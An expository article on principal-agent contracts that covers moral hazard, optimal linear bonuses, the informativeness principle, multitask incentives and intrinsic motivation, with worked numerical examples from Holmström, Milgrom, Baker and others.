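# Intrinsic motivation and moral hazard in principal-agent contracts

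## Hidden effort, pay and reasons to work

A principal-agent contract is an agreement between a principal, who wants work done and sets the terms, and an agent, who does the work and chooses how. The agent may be a person, a firm or, in recent writing, an AI system. Moral hazard is the problem that arises when the agent's actions affect the principal but she cannot observe them or write them into the contract. She can then pay for something she can measure, or rely on the agent's intrinsic motivation, meaning any reason he has to do the work other than pay or penalty. Economists have worked out the theory of such pay in mathematical detail since the 1970s, but they took up intrinsic motivation later.

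*Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) uses the example of a machine that keeps breaking down. The owner hires a repairman, whose care determines how long the machine will run, on average, before it fails again. She cannot judge his care and sees only when the machine next breaks down, which also depends on luck. A sloppy repair may last a year, and a careful one may fail within a week. A flat fee gives him no financial reason to be careful. Paying him by running time does, but it makes his income depend on events he only partly controls, and he will want compensation for that risk.

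Besley and Ghatak (2014), in *Solving Agency Problems*, trace every agency problem to two assumptions, that the agent's interests may differ from the principal's and that his actions are hard to monitor. The problem arises only if both hold. If a machine's owner could watch the repairman and judge his work, she would simply pay him for taking care. Motivation belongs in the theory because a repairman who cared as much as she did about the machine running well would not need watching.

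### Two constraints on any contract

Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), lays out the standard version of the problem. The principal offers a contract, the agent accepts it and chooses his effort, e, chance affects the output, both sides see the output, and the principal pays. When they sign, both have the same information, including each other's preferences, and they agree on the odds. The agent therefore has no secret about what kind of worker he is and hides only what he does after signing.

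Any contract the principal offers must meet two conditions. The agent must accept it, so his expected pay, after allowing for his effort and the discomfort of any risk, must be worth at least as much to him as his best alternative. Economists call this the participation constraint. He must also prefer the level of effort she wants to any other, given how she will pay him. This is the incentive constraint, and it arises because effort is hidden. A clause requiring the agent to be careful has no effect if he is better off being careless and nobody can tell.

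Under the participation constraint, the agent will refuse the job unless the principal compensates him for any burden she puts on him. A riskier contract therefore needs higher average pay, so in the model both sides want the cheapest way of motivating the work, though Holmström notes that practice may differ.

The first-best is the outcome the parties would choose if they could observe effort and contract on it. Mathematically, it is the best contract without the incentive constraint. Sometimes the parties can reach it even though effort is hidden. If luck plays no part, the principal can infer effort from output, so she can offer a fixed wage for hitting the target and nothing for missing it. If luck has a limited range, so that a diligent agent's output never falls below some level, she can punish anything lower without the risk of punishing a diligent agent. And if the agent does not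 mind risk, she can rent him the machine for a fixed fee and let him keep whatever it earns. He then bears the full consequences of his effort, so he chooses the first-best level.

Renting out the job works only if the agent can pay what the asset is worth, and Besley and Ghatak point out that most agents are not rich enough. If the agent borrows the money, the bank faces the same problem the principal had, because repayment depends on effort that the bank cannot see.

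### Risk against incentives in the one-task model

Usually, luck affects the outcome, the agent dislikes risk, and no outcome proves how hard the agent worked. The small model of this case used here follows the derivation in *Incentives and Careers in Organizations* (Gibbons, 1996), but uses a specific cost of effort.

The agent's output is x = e + ε, where e is his effort and ε is normally distributed noise with mean zero and variance s². The principal pays him w + bx, where w is a fixed salary and b is the bonus per unit of output. Effort costs the agent ce²/2, so each additional unit costs him more than the last. His risk aversion, r, is assumed not to change with his wealth, and the principal is risk-neutral.

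Under these assumptions the contract is worth as much to the agent as a certain sum of money, known as his certainty equivalent:

w + be − ce²/2 − rb²s²/2

That is expected pay minus the cost of effort and a risk premium. His pay has variance b²s², so the premium, which is what he would give up to remove the uncertainty, is rb²s²/2.

The agent now chooses his effort, e. One more unit brings him b at a marginal cost of ce, so he stops where the two are equal, at e = b/c. His effort doesn't depend on the salary, w. A higher w makes the job more attractive but gives him no reason to work harder once he has it.

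The principal expects to keep (1 − b)e − w. Adding her share to his makes every payment between them cancel, and the total surplus is

e − ce²/2 − rb²s²/2

Since w only divides this sum, both parties gain from choosing the b that makes it largest and settling the division through the salary. Putting e = b/c into the surplus gives b/c − b²/(2c) − rb²s²/2. Its slope with respect to b is 1/c − b/c − rbs², and setting that to zero gives the best bonus rate:

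b = 1/(1 + rcs²)

The agent's optimal share of output always lies between zero, which gives him full insurance but no incentive, and one, which gives him the full incentive but all the risk. The share is lower when he is more risk-averse or when output is a noisier measure of effort. It is also lower when c is high, because effort then responds weakly to pay and the same exposure to risk yields less work.

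Suppose c = 1, r = 2 and s² = 0.5. The best bonus rate is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5.

| Contract | Effort | Output less cost of effort | Cost of risk | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| b = 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| First-best (effort observed, flat pay) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Even the best contract loses half of the gain the parties could have had. Half of this 0.25 loss comes from the agent working less, and the other half from his discomfort with an uncertain income. Paying him the whole value of his output restores first-best effort, but the risk he bears then cancels the entire gain, leaving the two no better off than with no contract.

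Prendergast (1999), in *The Provision of Incentives in Firms*, found considerable evidence that people respond to performance pay, but less evidence that employers design contracts as the theory predicts. The model also assumes that x is everything the principal cares about. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, called this a strong assumption that had gone unremarked. It fails when a job has several tasks and the measure captures only some of them.

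### Which signals belong in the contract

If noise makes incentives expensive, better information should make them cheaper. Holmstrom's 1979 paper showed that an additional signal improves the contract if and only if it provides information about the agent's effort that the measures already in the contract do not. Economists call this the informativeness principle.

Suppose the owner can find out which part failed. For the same running time, the best contract pays the repairman more if the failure was in a part he had no control over than if it was in a part he was responsible for.

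Car insurance illustrates the other half of the rule, which is when to leave a signal out of a contract. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explained in *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2016* (2016) that insurers rarely reimburse drivers in full because full cover invites carelessness. If a driver's care affects whether he has an accident but not how bad it is, the size of the repair bill adds no evidence about his care beyond the accident itself. Holmstrom showed that in this case an insurer who does not mind risk should charge a fixed deductible and pay everything above it.

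Even a very noisy signal of effort can improve the contract, despite the agent's dislike of risk, provided it costs nothing to collect. A small weight on the new signal strengthens the incentive in proportion to the weight, while the added risk grows with the square of the weight and so is negligible when the weight is small. In the numerical example, averaging the first reading of effort with a second, equally noisy and independent one would halve the variance to 0.25. The best bonus rate would then rise to two thirds and the surplus from 0.25 to 0.33.

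The principle also contradicts the common view that people should be held accountable only for what they control. If a heatwave stops machines all over town, other repairmen's results help the owner tell bad luck from bad work, so her repairman's contract should take those results into account even though he has no influence over them.

As Holmström remarks in the lecture, the best contract oddly rewards and punishes the agent exactly as if the principal were using the output to judge whether he had slacked. She designed the contract and can work out what effort it will induce, so she has nothing left to infer when the output arrives. She still has to commit to acting on the evidence, because otherwise he would have no reason to behave as she predicts.

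*The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* describes the result as widely believed to be the most robust in the moral hazard literature, and researchers have used it as a yardstick for executive pay. It has limits, several of which Holmstrom noted himself. A principal can use it to determine whether a signal has value but not how much, so it doesn't distinguish a cheap signal from an expensive one. If she has restricted herself to a simple form of contract, an informative signal may not help. The proof also assumes that the agent has a single best response to the contract, which Holmstrom conceded was very hard to check outside particular examples.

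### Why pay so often follows a straight line

The one-task model assumed linear pay, with the same bonus for every unit, but nothing in the general theory justifies that assumption. In Holmstrom's numerical version of the repair contract, the best payment follows the curve (1/4 + x/2)², where x is the money the machine earns before it breaks down. Other assumptions about luck produce curves of other shapes.

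Linear pay is even harder to justify with the normal noise assumed above. Gibbons recounts how James Mirrlees showed in 1974 that a crude two-step contract beats the best linear one. The principal pays a fixed wage in nearly all circumstances and imposes a severe penalty if output falls below some very low threshold. With normal noise, an extremely bad result is overwhelming evidence of low effort, so she can keep lowering the threshold and raising the penalty to get as close to the first-best as she likes. No employer does this, but an economist who simply assumes linear pay is ignoring what the model implies.

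Holmström and Milgrom (1987), in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, found the flaw in Mirrlees's example: the agent chooses his effort only once, whereas a real worker adjusts it as he sees how things are going. Holmström gives the case of a salesperson who earns a bonus for reaching a monthly target. A week before the end of the month, she may already have reached it or be hopelessly short. Either way, her best move is to hold back sales and count them towards next month. Linear pay removes this temptation because the next sale is always worth the same to her.

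In their model, the agent works through many short periods and chooses his effort afresh in each one, after seeing his results so far. Effort in one period doesn't affect outcomes in another, and his attitude to risk doesn't change as his earnings build up. He and the principal therefore face the same problem in every period, so the best contract repeats the same terms each time. This makes his total pay linear in his results. For example, if a day with a sale pays 60 and a day without one pays 40, over 20 days he earns 800 plus 20 for every sale, whatever order the sales came in. When the periods become very short, the solution is the same as if the agent had chosen his effort once and the principal had been limited to linear pay. The formula for b therefore still holds, with a better argument to support it.

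It is open to doubt how much the argument proves. Gibbons thought its assumptions too strong for it to really justify linear contracts, and valued it more for its warning that non-linear pay invites gaming. The separation between periods is certainly a strong assumption, since a repair botched on Monday may stop the machine on Thursday. Later theorists have derived linear contracts from a different argument. *When are Robust Contracts Linear?* (Walton and Carroll, 2019) studies a principal who does not know everything the agent might do and wants the best worst-case payoff, and finds linear contracts optimal across a broad range of such models.

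### Three reasons to work without a bonus

In the one-task model, effort is zero when b is zero. Yet most employees, as Holmström notes, are on fixed pay, and firms use performance pay rather sparingly. Supervision, office rules and restrictions on outside work explain some of the work those employees do. At least three reasons that the model leaves out could explain the rest.

The repairman may enjoy taking machines apart, up to a point. The model represents this as a cost of effort that falls at first instead of rising, and Holmström observes that such an agent will put in some effort even with no incentive pay.

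An agent may care about the outcome the principal wants. For example, an agent responsible for a hospital ventilator may want it to run because patients need it. This kind of intrinsic motivation is called mission motivation.

The agent may also care how others see him. Holmström treats the wish for appreciation as a career concern, in which employees work hard to impress whoever decides on their future. Part of this motive is the prospect of later pay, since a good impression leads to promotion. But people also want regard for its own sake, and they want to think well of themselves. Bénabou and Tirole's *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* bases its theory on the separate motives of altruism, greed and concern for reputation or self-respect.

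Motives can be divided more finely. Ghatak's *Pro-social Motivation & Incentives* lists seven, including identity and commitment to one's own group, which do not fit neatly under any of these headings.

Ghatak's basic model in *Incentives and Organizational Design with Motivated Agents* (2026) combines warm glow, agreement with the mission and enjoyment of the task into a single term, θ. Effort becomes e = (b + θ)/c. This simplification is harmless for his question, which is how large a bonus a motivated agent needs. With c = 1 and θ = 0.5, the agent supplies effort of 0.5 with no bonus, as much as the unmotivated agent above supplied with the best bonus, and his income doesn't depend on luck. The simplification causes problems when a principal treats θ as a fixed trait and bases other decisions on it.

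Agents with the same θ may put their effort into different tasks, depending on why they work. A man who wants the ventilator to run will do the dull checks if they matter. A man who enjoys dismantling machines may dismantle one that only needed a new fuse. A man who wants to be admired will put his effort where it shows, and Holmström warns that career incentives can be lopsided because some signs of performance are more visible than others. A fixed wage and wide discretion therefore suit the first man far better than the other two.

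The participation constraint also differs between these workers. The enthusiast will accept lower pay from any employer with interesting machines. The man with a mission accepts it because he is working for the hospital, so he has no reason to keep accepting it if the hospital sells the workshop to a company whose purpose he doesn't care about. If the new owner also stops telling people who did which repair, the man who worked for admiration loses his reason to accept lower pay too, while the enthusiast may hardly notice.

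A principal's most expensive mistake is to misjudge how a bonus affects motivation. The formula e = (b + θ)/c adds money to motivation, an assumption that Ghatak notes can fail. Bénabou and Tirole explain that a reward can make people doubt why someone did a good deed. A worker who wants others to think him generous therefore gets less credit once he is paid for it, and this loss may offset part of the bonus's effect or outweigh it. Suppose c = 1, the worker's motivation of 0.5 comes entirely from wanting others' regard, and a bonus of 0.2 makes observers suspicious enough to cut that motivation to 0.2. Effort then falls from 0.5 to 0.4, whereas a principal who thought the worker was motivated by love of the work would have expected it to rise to 0.7.

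## Several tasks, only some of them measurable

A bonus can also do harm even if it leaves the agent's motivation unchanged. If his job has two parts and his pay depends on only one, he may shift effort to that part from the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, built the standard model of this problem. Their leading example was a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills on the test. The opponents thought a fixed salary would be better than pay based only on what tests can measure.

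The supporters reasoned as in the one-task model, where effort is a single quantity and more of it is better. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model shows when the opponents are right.

### Two efforts and one cost

The agent now chooses two efforts, e1 and e2. For a teacher, e1 might be drilling basic skills and e2 teaching pupils to think. The efforts are worth B(e1, e2) to the principal and cost the agent C(e1, e2). The principal sees only a noisy signal of each effort, x1 = e1 + ε1 and x2 = e2 + ε2, and pays w + b1x1 + b2x2. Holmstrom and Milgrom justified linear pay with their 1987 argument. They thought it best suited to pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year, and admitted applying it beyond those cases.

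The tasks affect each other through the agent's cost of effort. B1 and B2 are the marginal values of effort on each task, and C1 and C2 are its marginal costs to the agent. C11 is the rate at which C1 rises as the agent does more of task 1, and C22 is the same for task 2. C12 is the amount that one more unit of either task adds to the marginal cost of the other. When C12 is positive, the tasks are substitutes, as when an hour of drilling leaves a teacher with less energy for discussion. When it is negative, they are complements, and doing one makes the other easier.

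If C12 is zero and the errors in the two signals are unrelated, the principal can ignore one task when setting the bonus for the other. The best rate on task 1 is then B1/(1 + rs²C11), the one-task formula with C11 in place of c.

Now suppose nobody can measure task 2. The principal has only one bonus rate, b, which applies to task 1. The agent works on task 1 until C1 = b, and on task 2 until C2 = 0, the point at which more work on it becomes a burden.

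If she raises b a little, he does more of task 1. To keep C2 at zero, he must change e2 by −C12/C22 for each extra unit of e1. With this adjustment, the marginal cost of task 1 rises by C11 − C12²/C22 per unit of e1, so e1 grows by 1/(C11 − C12²/C22) for each unit added to b.

Each extra unit of e1 is worth B1 to the principal, less the B2C12/C22 she loses on task 2, and it costs the agent b. The shift in e2 costs him nothing at the margin, because C2 is zero. The cost of risk meanwhile rises by rbs² for each unit added to b. Setting the net gain equal to the extra cost of risk gives

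b = (B1 − B2C12/C22) / (1 + rs²(C11 − C12²/C22))

The numerator is the value of task 1 minus the value of what it displaces. The denominator is the usual risk term, adjusted for how strongly the agent responds.

The formula has no term for how the two tasks combine in B. Pupils may be unable to reason about a text they cannot read, which makes the two kinds of teaching complementary for the school. But the teacher responds to his own costs and pay, so only the link between the tasks in C changes how he divides his effort.

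### Three values of the bonus

Take B = e1 + e2, rs² = 1 and

C = e1²/2 + e2²/2 + k·e1·e2 − 0.6(e1 + e2)

The last term makes the agent willing to do some of each task unpaid. Here C11 = C22 = 1 and C12 = k, so the formula reduces to b = (1 − k)/(2 − k²).

| k | Best b | Effort on each task with no bonus | e1 with best b | e2 with best b | Gain from the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (complements) | 0.86 | 1.20 | 2.34 | 1.77 | 0.86 |
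| 0 (unrelated) | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.10 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 (substitutes) | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

With k = 0, the bonus is 0.5, as in the one-task example, which also had rs² = 1. The agent does more of task 1 and the same amount of task 2 as before.

With k = −0.5, each extra unit of task 1 adds half a unit of task 2, so the numerator rises to 1.5. The agent also responds more strongly to a given bonus, which lowers the denominator from 2 to 1.75. Both changes raise the optimal bonus, and paying for test scores is then a good way to get the teaching that tests don't measure.

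With k = 0.5, each extra unit of task 1 displaces half a unit of task 2, and the numerator falls to 0.5. The denominator is again 1.75, because an agent who can shift effort from one task to the other also responds strongly to pay. The best rate is therefore only 0.29, and any rate above 0.57 leaves the two parties worse off than no bonus. The strong response to pay would justify a higher rate if the extra effort on task 1 did not reduce task 2.

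The low rate is best only if there is unpaid effort to protect. Without the 0.6 term, and with k still at 0.5, the agent does none of task 2 whatever the principal pays for task 1. A bonus for task 1 then can't draw effort away from task 2, so the best bonus goes back up to 0.5. Holmstrom and Milgrom pointed out that ignoring unpaid effort is harmless when there is one task, because such effort doesn't affect the best contract. With several tasks it can matter a great deal, and in their teaching example they explicitly assumed that teachers would teach some higher-order thinking without extra pay.

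The best bonus can even be negative. If task 2 were worth three times as much as task 1 in the example, with k = 0.5, the formula would give −0.29, a fine for good test results. A teacher could avoid the fine by telling his pupils to leave the answers blank. If an agent can lower his measured performance so easily, the principal does best to set the bonus at zero. The noise in the signal affects the size of b but not its sign, so b can be negative even when the measure of task 1 is perfectly accurate.

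Often the second task can be measured, but only poorly. In Holmström's example, a firm can count a salesperson's sales exactly but has only patchy customer feedback on what she does for its reputation. The firm should pay her the full value of each sale if the two tasks don't compete for her time, and less if they do. A small cut from the full rate loses only sales that were barely worth her effort, and it makes work on reputation cheaper to motivate.

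The size of the cut depends on the quality of the feedback. Suppose k = 0.5, each task is worth 1 per unit of effort and sales are counted without noise. With perfect feedback, the best bonus on sales is 1. If the feedback is noisy enough that rs² = 1 for the task it measures, the best sales bonus falls to 0.75, alongside a bonus of 0.5 on the feedback score. With no feedback, the best sales bonus falls to 0.5. The sales count is equally accurate in all three cases, which is why Holmstrom and Milgrom insisted that nobody can work out the right incentive for one activity by studying that activity alone.

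### The home contractor

Holmstrom and Milgrom thought it odd that contracts for home remodelling seldom include a bonus for finishing on time. Delays are common and can badly disrupt a household, and commercial building contracts often contain such clauses. Their explanation was that commercial work is more standardised, so the buyer can specify and check its quality, which a homeowner often cannot do. They conceded that homeowners may also keep changing the design, which would nullify any deadline.

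Their first proposition formalises the explanation. Let e1 be the effort the contractor puts into finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and e2 his care, courtesy and good advice, which she cannot. (The paper numbers these two the other way round.) Three assumptions do the work:

- Effort on the two tasks is perfectly interchangeable for him, so his cost depends only on the total, e1 + e2.
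- He likes working up to a point. His cost is lowest at some positive total, T, and he would do that much for a fixed fee.
- Care is essential. Without any, the job is worth nothing to the homeowner, however quickly he finishes.

Under these assumptions, a fixed fee is the best linear contract. The proof compares it with a bonus and with a penalty for finishing on time.

With b = 0, the contractor works T in total and does not mind how he divides it, so the homeowner asks for the division she likes best. She gets a job with positive value, the contractor's cost is as low as it can be, and he bears no risk.

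When b is above zero, only the time he spends on speed earns him money, though an hour of care costs him just as much. He therefore spends no time on care, and the job is worth nothing. His cost is no lower than before, since a total of T already minimized it, and he may now bear risk as well.

If b is below zero, he avoids the penalised task and puts all of T into care. The homeowner could have asked for that division under the fixed fee, without making his income uncertain, so she cannot gain from the penalty.

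In the one-task model, the principal weakens incentives only to spare the agent risk. Here she removes them altogether, even if the contractor does not mind risk, because they would direct his effort to the wrong tasks.

For example, suppose the job is worth 2√(e1e2) and the contractor's cost is (e1 + e2 − 1)²/2, so that T = 1. For a fixed fee, he spends 0.5 on each task, and the surplus is 1. With a bonus of 0.2, he works 20% more but spends all of it on speed, so the job is worth nothing and the surplus is −0.02 before any cost of risk. A bonus of 0.01 would reduce the surplus by almost as much.

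### What the fixed fee asks of the agent

The fixed fee works in this example because the contractor is willing to do a whole unit of work without a bonus. If he disliked work from the first minute, T would be zero and he would do no work for a fixed fee. With a bonus he would work fast but carelessly, which is worth nothing to the homeowner. The proposition would still be trivially true, because no contract would do better than a fixed fee, but the homeowner would do best not to hire him.

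If careless work had some value, the conclusion would be reversed for this contractor, because a bonus for speed would get the client a badly built kitchen and a fixed fee would get her none. Even in the original example, the fixed fee gets her less than she would like. If she could observe and contract on both kinds of effort, the contractor would work twice as much and the surplus would be 1.5 instead of 1.

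The proof also depends on the contractor following instructions when he is indifferent between options. Economists commonly assume this. For instance, *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts*, a 2026 paper on multitask pay, assumes that the agent breaks ties in the principal's favour. The assumption matters more than usual here because a fixed fee leaves the contractor indifferent between all the ways he could divide his time.

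Suppose he finds fast work more pleasant than careful work, by just 0.01 per unit of effort. He then does only fast work, and the homeowner gets nothing for her fixed fee. She could make him indifferent again by penalizing fast work by exactly 0.01 per unit of effort, but she would have to know his tastes that precisely. But a contractor who cares even slightly how the kitchen turns out will divide his effort the way she wants without instructions.

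Such a small preference has a large effect because the model assumes that the two kinds of effort are perfectly interchangeable. In the earlier example with k = 0.5, a small preference or a small bonus shifts effort only a little, and the best bonus is low but positive. Bond and Gomes (2009), in *Multitask principal-agent problems*, studied a related class of models and found that even the best contracts were generally fragile, because a small change in circumstances could make the agent's effort collapse. The safer conclusion from the home contractor example seems to be that unmeasured work is a reason to lower the bonus on measured work, since a bonus of exactly zero requires the stronger assumptions.

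Those assumptions are more plausible for some jobs than for others. A bricklayer on piece rates can nearly always work faster by lowering quality, and Holmstrom and Milgrom noted that manufacturers who pay by the piece often inspect quality closely. They also warned against rewarding people for individual projects when those people must also contribute to a team and nobody can tell who contributed what.

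### Banning what the principal cannot ration

A principal who cannot reward a task can still encourage the agent to do it by limiting other activities that compete for the agent's effort. The principal can lower the bonus on a competing task or restrict the agent's personal activities during working hours.

Holmstrom and Milgrom assumed that an employer can ban a private activity but cannot limit the time spent on it. For example, an office can enforce a ban on personal phone calls far more easily than a rule limiting them to 2% of the day. The employee has one task for the firm, which the firm measures with noise, and several private activities that benefit only him. Each extra hour on a private activity is worth less to him than the last, and he stops when another hour would be worth only what he would earn by working.

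Suppose an hour's work is worth 20 to the firm, while the value of a private activity to the employee starts at 30 an hour and falls steadily by 10 for each hour he spends on it. If his bonus for working is 5 an hour, he spends two and a half hours on the activity and gains 43.75. The firm would have gained 50 from the same time, so the two sides together gain from a ban. If his bonus is 15, he stops after an hour and a half, having gained 33.75 from time worth 30 to the firm. The activity should then be allowed, and the firm can benefit too, because he will accept a lower salary in return for the freedom.

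An employer should give workers more freedom when she is better able to reward their work. Noisy measurement leads to a low bonus, which in turn leads the employer to ban more activities. On this account, the rigid rules of a bureaucracy are a reasonable response to work that is hard to measure, and a salesperson on commission should have more liberty than an official on a salary. Holmstrom and Milgrom also predicted that people who work from home would depend more on performance pay, since an employer has little control over what else they do there.

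An employer may have reason to ban the more valuable of two activities, because the choice depends on how much time the employee would spend on each at his current bonus. Even if one activity is worth more than the other for any given amount of time, it may still be the one to ban because he would spend the whole afternoon on it.

### Employee or contractor

Some unmeasured work affects the value of an asset. A delivery driver makes deliveries, which the firm can count, and also looks after a van. Careful driving and regular maintenance keep up the van's value, but that value is hard to establish until somebody sells the van. Holmstrom and Milgrom observed that accountants mostly avoid the problem by valuing assets at historical cost less a fixed rate of depreciation. In their model, whoever owns the asset receives the change in its value.

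If the firm owns the van, the driver is like the home contractor. Any bonus per delivery makes him neglect the van, so if the firm needs him both to make deliveries and to look after the van, it should pay him a fixed wage and tell him how to divide his time.

If the driver owns the van, he already has a reason to look after it. Without a bonus for deliveries, he would protect the van by leaving it in the garage. He therefore needs a strong incentive to deliver, which balances his incentive to preserve the van. This arrangement exposes him to risk from both the noise in the measure of his deliveries and the uncertain value of the van.

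If both risks vanished, the owner-driver could receive the full value of his deliveries and would choose the first-best. As either risk grows, or as he becomes more risk-averse, ownership becomes less attractive, while an employed driver on a fixed wage is unaffected. The model therefore predicts that employment is better when performance is hard to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom cited a study of sales forces in the electronics industry in support of this prediction. Most economists at the time explained the boundaries of firms by how far assets were tailored to one relationship, and this model added measurement as a separate factor.

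The theory predicts a stark contrast in pay between employees and contractors, similar to one in fast food. According to work cited by Holmstrom and Milgrom, the big chains owned about 30% of their outlets and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid royalties of at most 10% of sales and kept the remainder, while managers of company-owned outlets typically had no explicit incentive based on sales or profit. The two kinds of outlet were otherwise very similar. The comparison fits the theory but doesn't test it against other reasons for franchising. The prediction that an employee's bonus rate is exactly zero again depends on effort being interchangeable between tasks. Under a more general cost function, Holmstrom and Milgrom found only that the rate would be lower than a contractor's.

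Ownership, freedom and pay therefore tend to go together. Holmström describes employment and contracting as two systems. A contractor owns the long-term returns, earns high commissions and may work for others, while an employee earns a fixed wage, owns none of the returns and works for one firm. A firm that adopts only the commission from contracting gives its employees a reason to neglect everything the commission doesn't reward. Holmström admits he made this sort of mistake as a young corporate planner in Finland, when he proposed bringing market incentives inside the company.

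### Dividing tasks between people

If drilling and discussion compete for one teacher's attention, a school could assign them to different teachers. It can then give the teacher of basic skills a strong bonus based on test results, because he has no other teaching to neglect, and give the discussion teacher a weak bonus or none.

Holmstrom and Milgrom analysed a model with two identical agents and many small tasks, each with its own noisy measure. They showed that two agents should never share responsibility for a task. To make an agent work on a task, the principal must expose him to some of the risk in its measure. An agent who does half the task already bears that risk and can do the other half without bearing more, whereas the principal would have to compensate a second agent for the same risk.

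They then showed that one agent should have the tasks that are hardest to measure and the other those that are easiest. Even though the agents start out identical, the one with the hard-to-measure tasks should have less work and lower bonus rates.

Identical people are treated differently because effort is again interchangeable between tasks. Each agent must have the same effective bonus rate on all his tasks, or he would drop the ones that pay less, and that rate must be higher the more work he has. Suppose half the work has noisy measures and the other half has perfect ones. If the agents have equal workloads, they also have equal bonus rates, and the total cost of risk is the same whoever does the noisy tasks. If one agent starts with all the noisy tasks and a tenth of them are moved to his colleague, he has less to do and needs a lower bonus rate. The total cost of risk falls because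 this lower rate applies to most of the noise.

In a simple example, each agent's cost of effort is half the square of his workload, and r = 1. The quantities are scaled so that each agent starts with a workload of 1 and the noisy tasks have a total variance of 1. The move then raises the total cost of effort from 1 to 1.01 and cuts the cost of risk from 0.5 to 0.425.

The model omits several considerations, as Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledged. A principal cannot always separate tasks. For example, one worker cannot supply the speed of a weld while another supplies its quality. If tasks are large, the need to share the work roughly evenly may outweigh the gain from sorting them. The errors in different measures may also be correlated. When the same bad luck affects two tasks, assigning them to different people lets the principal compare their results and keeps either person from bearing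 both losses.

Later work found a reason to keep jobs broad. Much of what an employer promises is informal, such as a discretionary bonus for good all-round work, and she keeps her promises because she wants the relationship to continue. Schöttner (2008), in *Relational Contracts, Multitasking, and Job Design*, studied such promises when three tasks share a single imperfect measure. Giving an agent an extra task strengthens the informal agreement with him, so a broad job is best when the formal measure would badly distort his effort. Ishihara (2020), in *On Multitasking and Job Design in Relational Contracts*, found that splitting tasks reduces misdirected effort but makes informal promises harder to sustain. In his basic model, splitting is best only if the parties put enough weight on the future.

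Wage floors can also remove the advantage of specialised jobs. In Kragl and Schöttner's model in *Wage Floors, Imperfect Performance Measures, and Optimal Job Design*, two specialists do the work more cheaply than one generalist, but a high enough floor leads the principal to dismiss one of them or abandon some tasks.

All the results from 1991 also assume that the agent divides his effort once and keeps to that division. Holmstrom and Milgrom hoped to extend the model to agents who learn how difficult their tasks are as they work, which would bear on when to rotate people between jobs. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026) presents what its author believes is the first dynamic version. In it, an investor can reward an entrepreneur for success but cannot see which approach he is working on.

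## Performance measures that misdirect effort

The home contractor's deadline measured speed well, but it did harm because it left out careful work. A measure can also be a poor guide to the work it is meant to capture. In 1975, before economists had a model of this problem, the management scholar Steven Kerr collected cases of organisations that reward one kind of behaviour while hoping for another. The updated version of his essay, *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), begins with the claim that people find out which activities are rewarded and then do them, or pretend to, often neglecting everything else. As Gibbons recounts, Kerr blamed a fascination with simple, countable standards and too much attention to the parts of a job that are easy to see.

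*Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993) describes three cases from American business. Managers at Heinz earned bonuses only if their division's earnings rose from the year before, so they shifted the timing of shipments and paid for services in advance. Salespeople at the credit-report firm Dun & Bradstreet earned commission only when a customer bought a larger subscription than the year before, and customers sued, alleging that salespeople had overstated the customers' past usage. Sears paid its car mechanics according to the profits on repairs customers authorised, and mechanics persuaded customers to authorise repairs they didn't need.

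The first two schemes had a threshold, which may have caused part of the trouble, as when a salesperson holds back sales once she has met her monthly target. Sears is a clearer example of a performance measure misdirecting effort. Its mechanics raised short-run profit, as the scheme intended, but damaged a reputation that was probably worth more.

Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that rewarding one while hoping for the other can be a sensible way to do it. Settling this dispute requires a model in which the measure and the goal can differ. Gibbons admitted, to his "continuing embarrassment", that the one-task model could not represent Kerr's idea of rewarding A while hoping for B.

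### An agent who knows when the measure is wrong

George Baker modeled misdirected effort in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992). The principal wants value, V, but no court could verify it, so she must base pay on a performance measure, P. After signing the contract but before choosing his effort, the agent learns the state of the world, meaning how much his effort will affect V and P. The principal never learns it. For instance, a mechanic knows whether a car needs new brakes, while head office sees only the bill.

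Let Ve be the value that one more unit of effort adds in a given state, and Pe the amount it adds to the measure. Suppose that effort costs the agent e²/2, that he does not mind risk, and that his pay is w + bP. One more unit of effort earns him bPe and costs him e, so he chooses

e = bPe

In that state, the surplus is the value he produces less the cost of his effort, or bVePe − b²Pe²/2. The principal has to choose b before anyone knows the state, so she wants the largest average surplus, bE[VePe] − b²E[Pe²]/2, where E stands for the average over all states. Setting its slope to zero gives

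b = E[VePe] / E[Pe²]

The numerator is large when effort raises the measure in the same states where it raises value. The denominator grows when effort has a large effect on the measure, and also when that effect varies widely across states.

Baker's numerical example has two equally likely states. Effort adds 10 to value and 5 to the measure in one state, and 5 to value and 10 to the measure in the other. The product of the two effects (VePe) averages 50, and the square of the effect on the measure (Pe²) averages 62.5, so the best bonus rate is 50/62.5, or 0.8.

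| State | Ve | Pe | First-best effort | Effort at b = 0.8 | Value produced | Measured performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure hard to move | 10 | 5 | 10 | 4 | 40 | 20 |
| Measure easy to move | 5 | 10 | 5 | 8 | 40 | 80 |

The bonus is high even though the two marginal effects are perfectly negatively correlated, because effort does some good in both states and any incentive is better than none. The correlation describes only how the two effects vary around their averages, which are both 7.5. The contract produces an average surplus of 20, against a first-best of 31.25. The agent works twice as hard in the state where his work is worth half as much, and measured performance quadruples while value stays the same.

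The agent's knowledge of the state lowers the surplus in this example. If he had to choose his effort before learning the state, he would respond to the average effect on the measure. The best bonus rate would then be 1, and he would supply effort of 7.5 in both states, for a surplus of 28.1. With a measure that rose and fell with value, knowing the state would instead raise the surplus to the first-best, because he would work hardest when his effort was most valuable.

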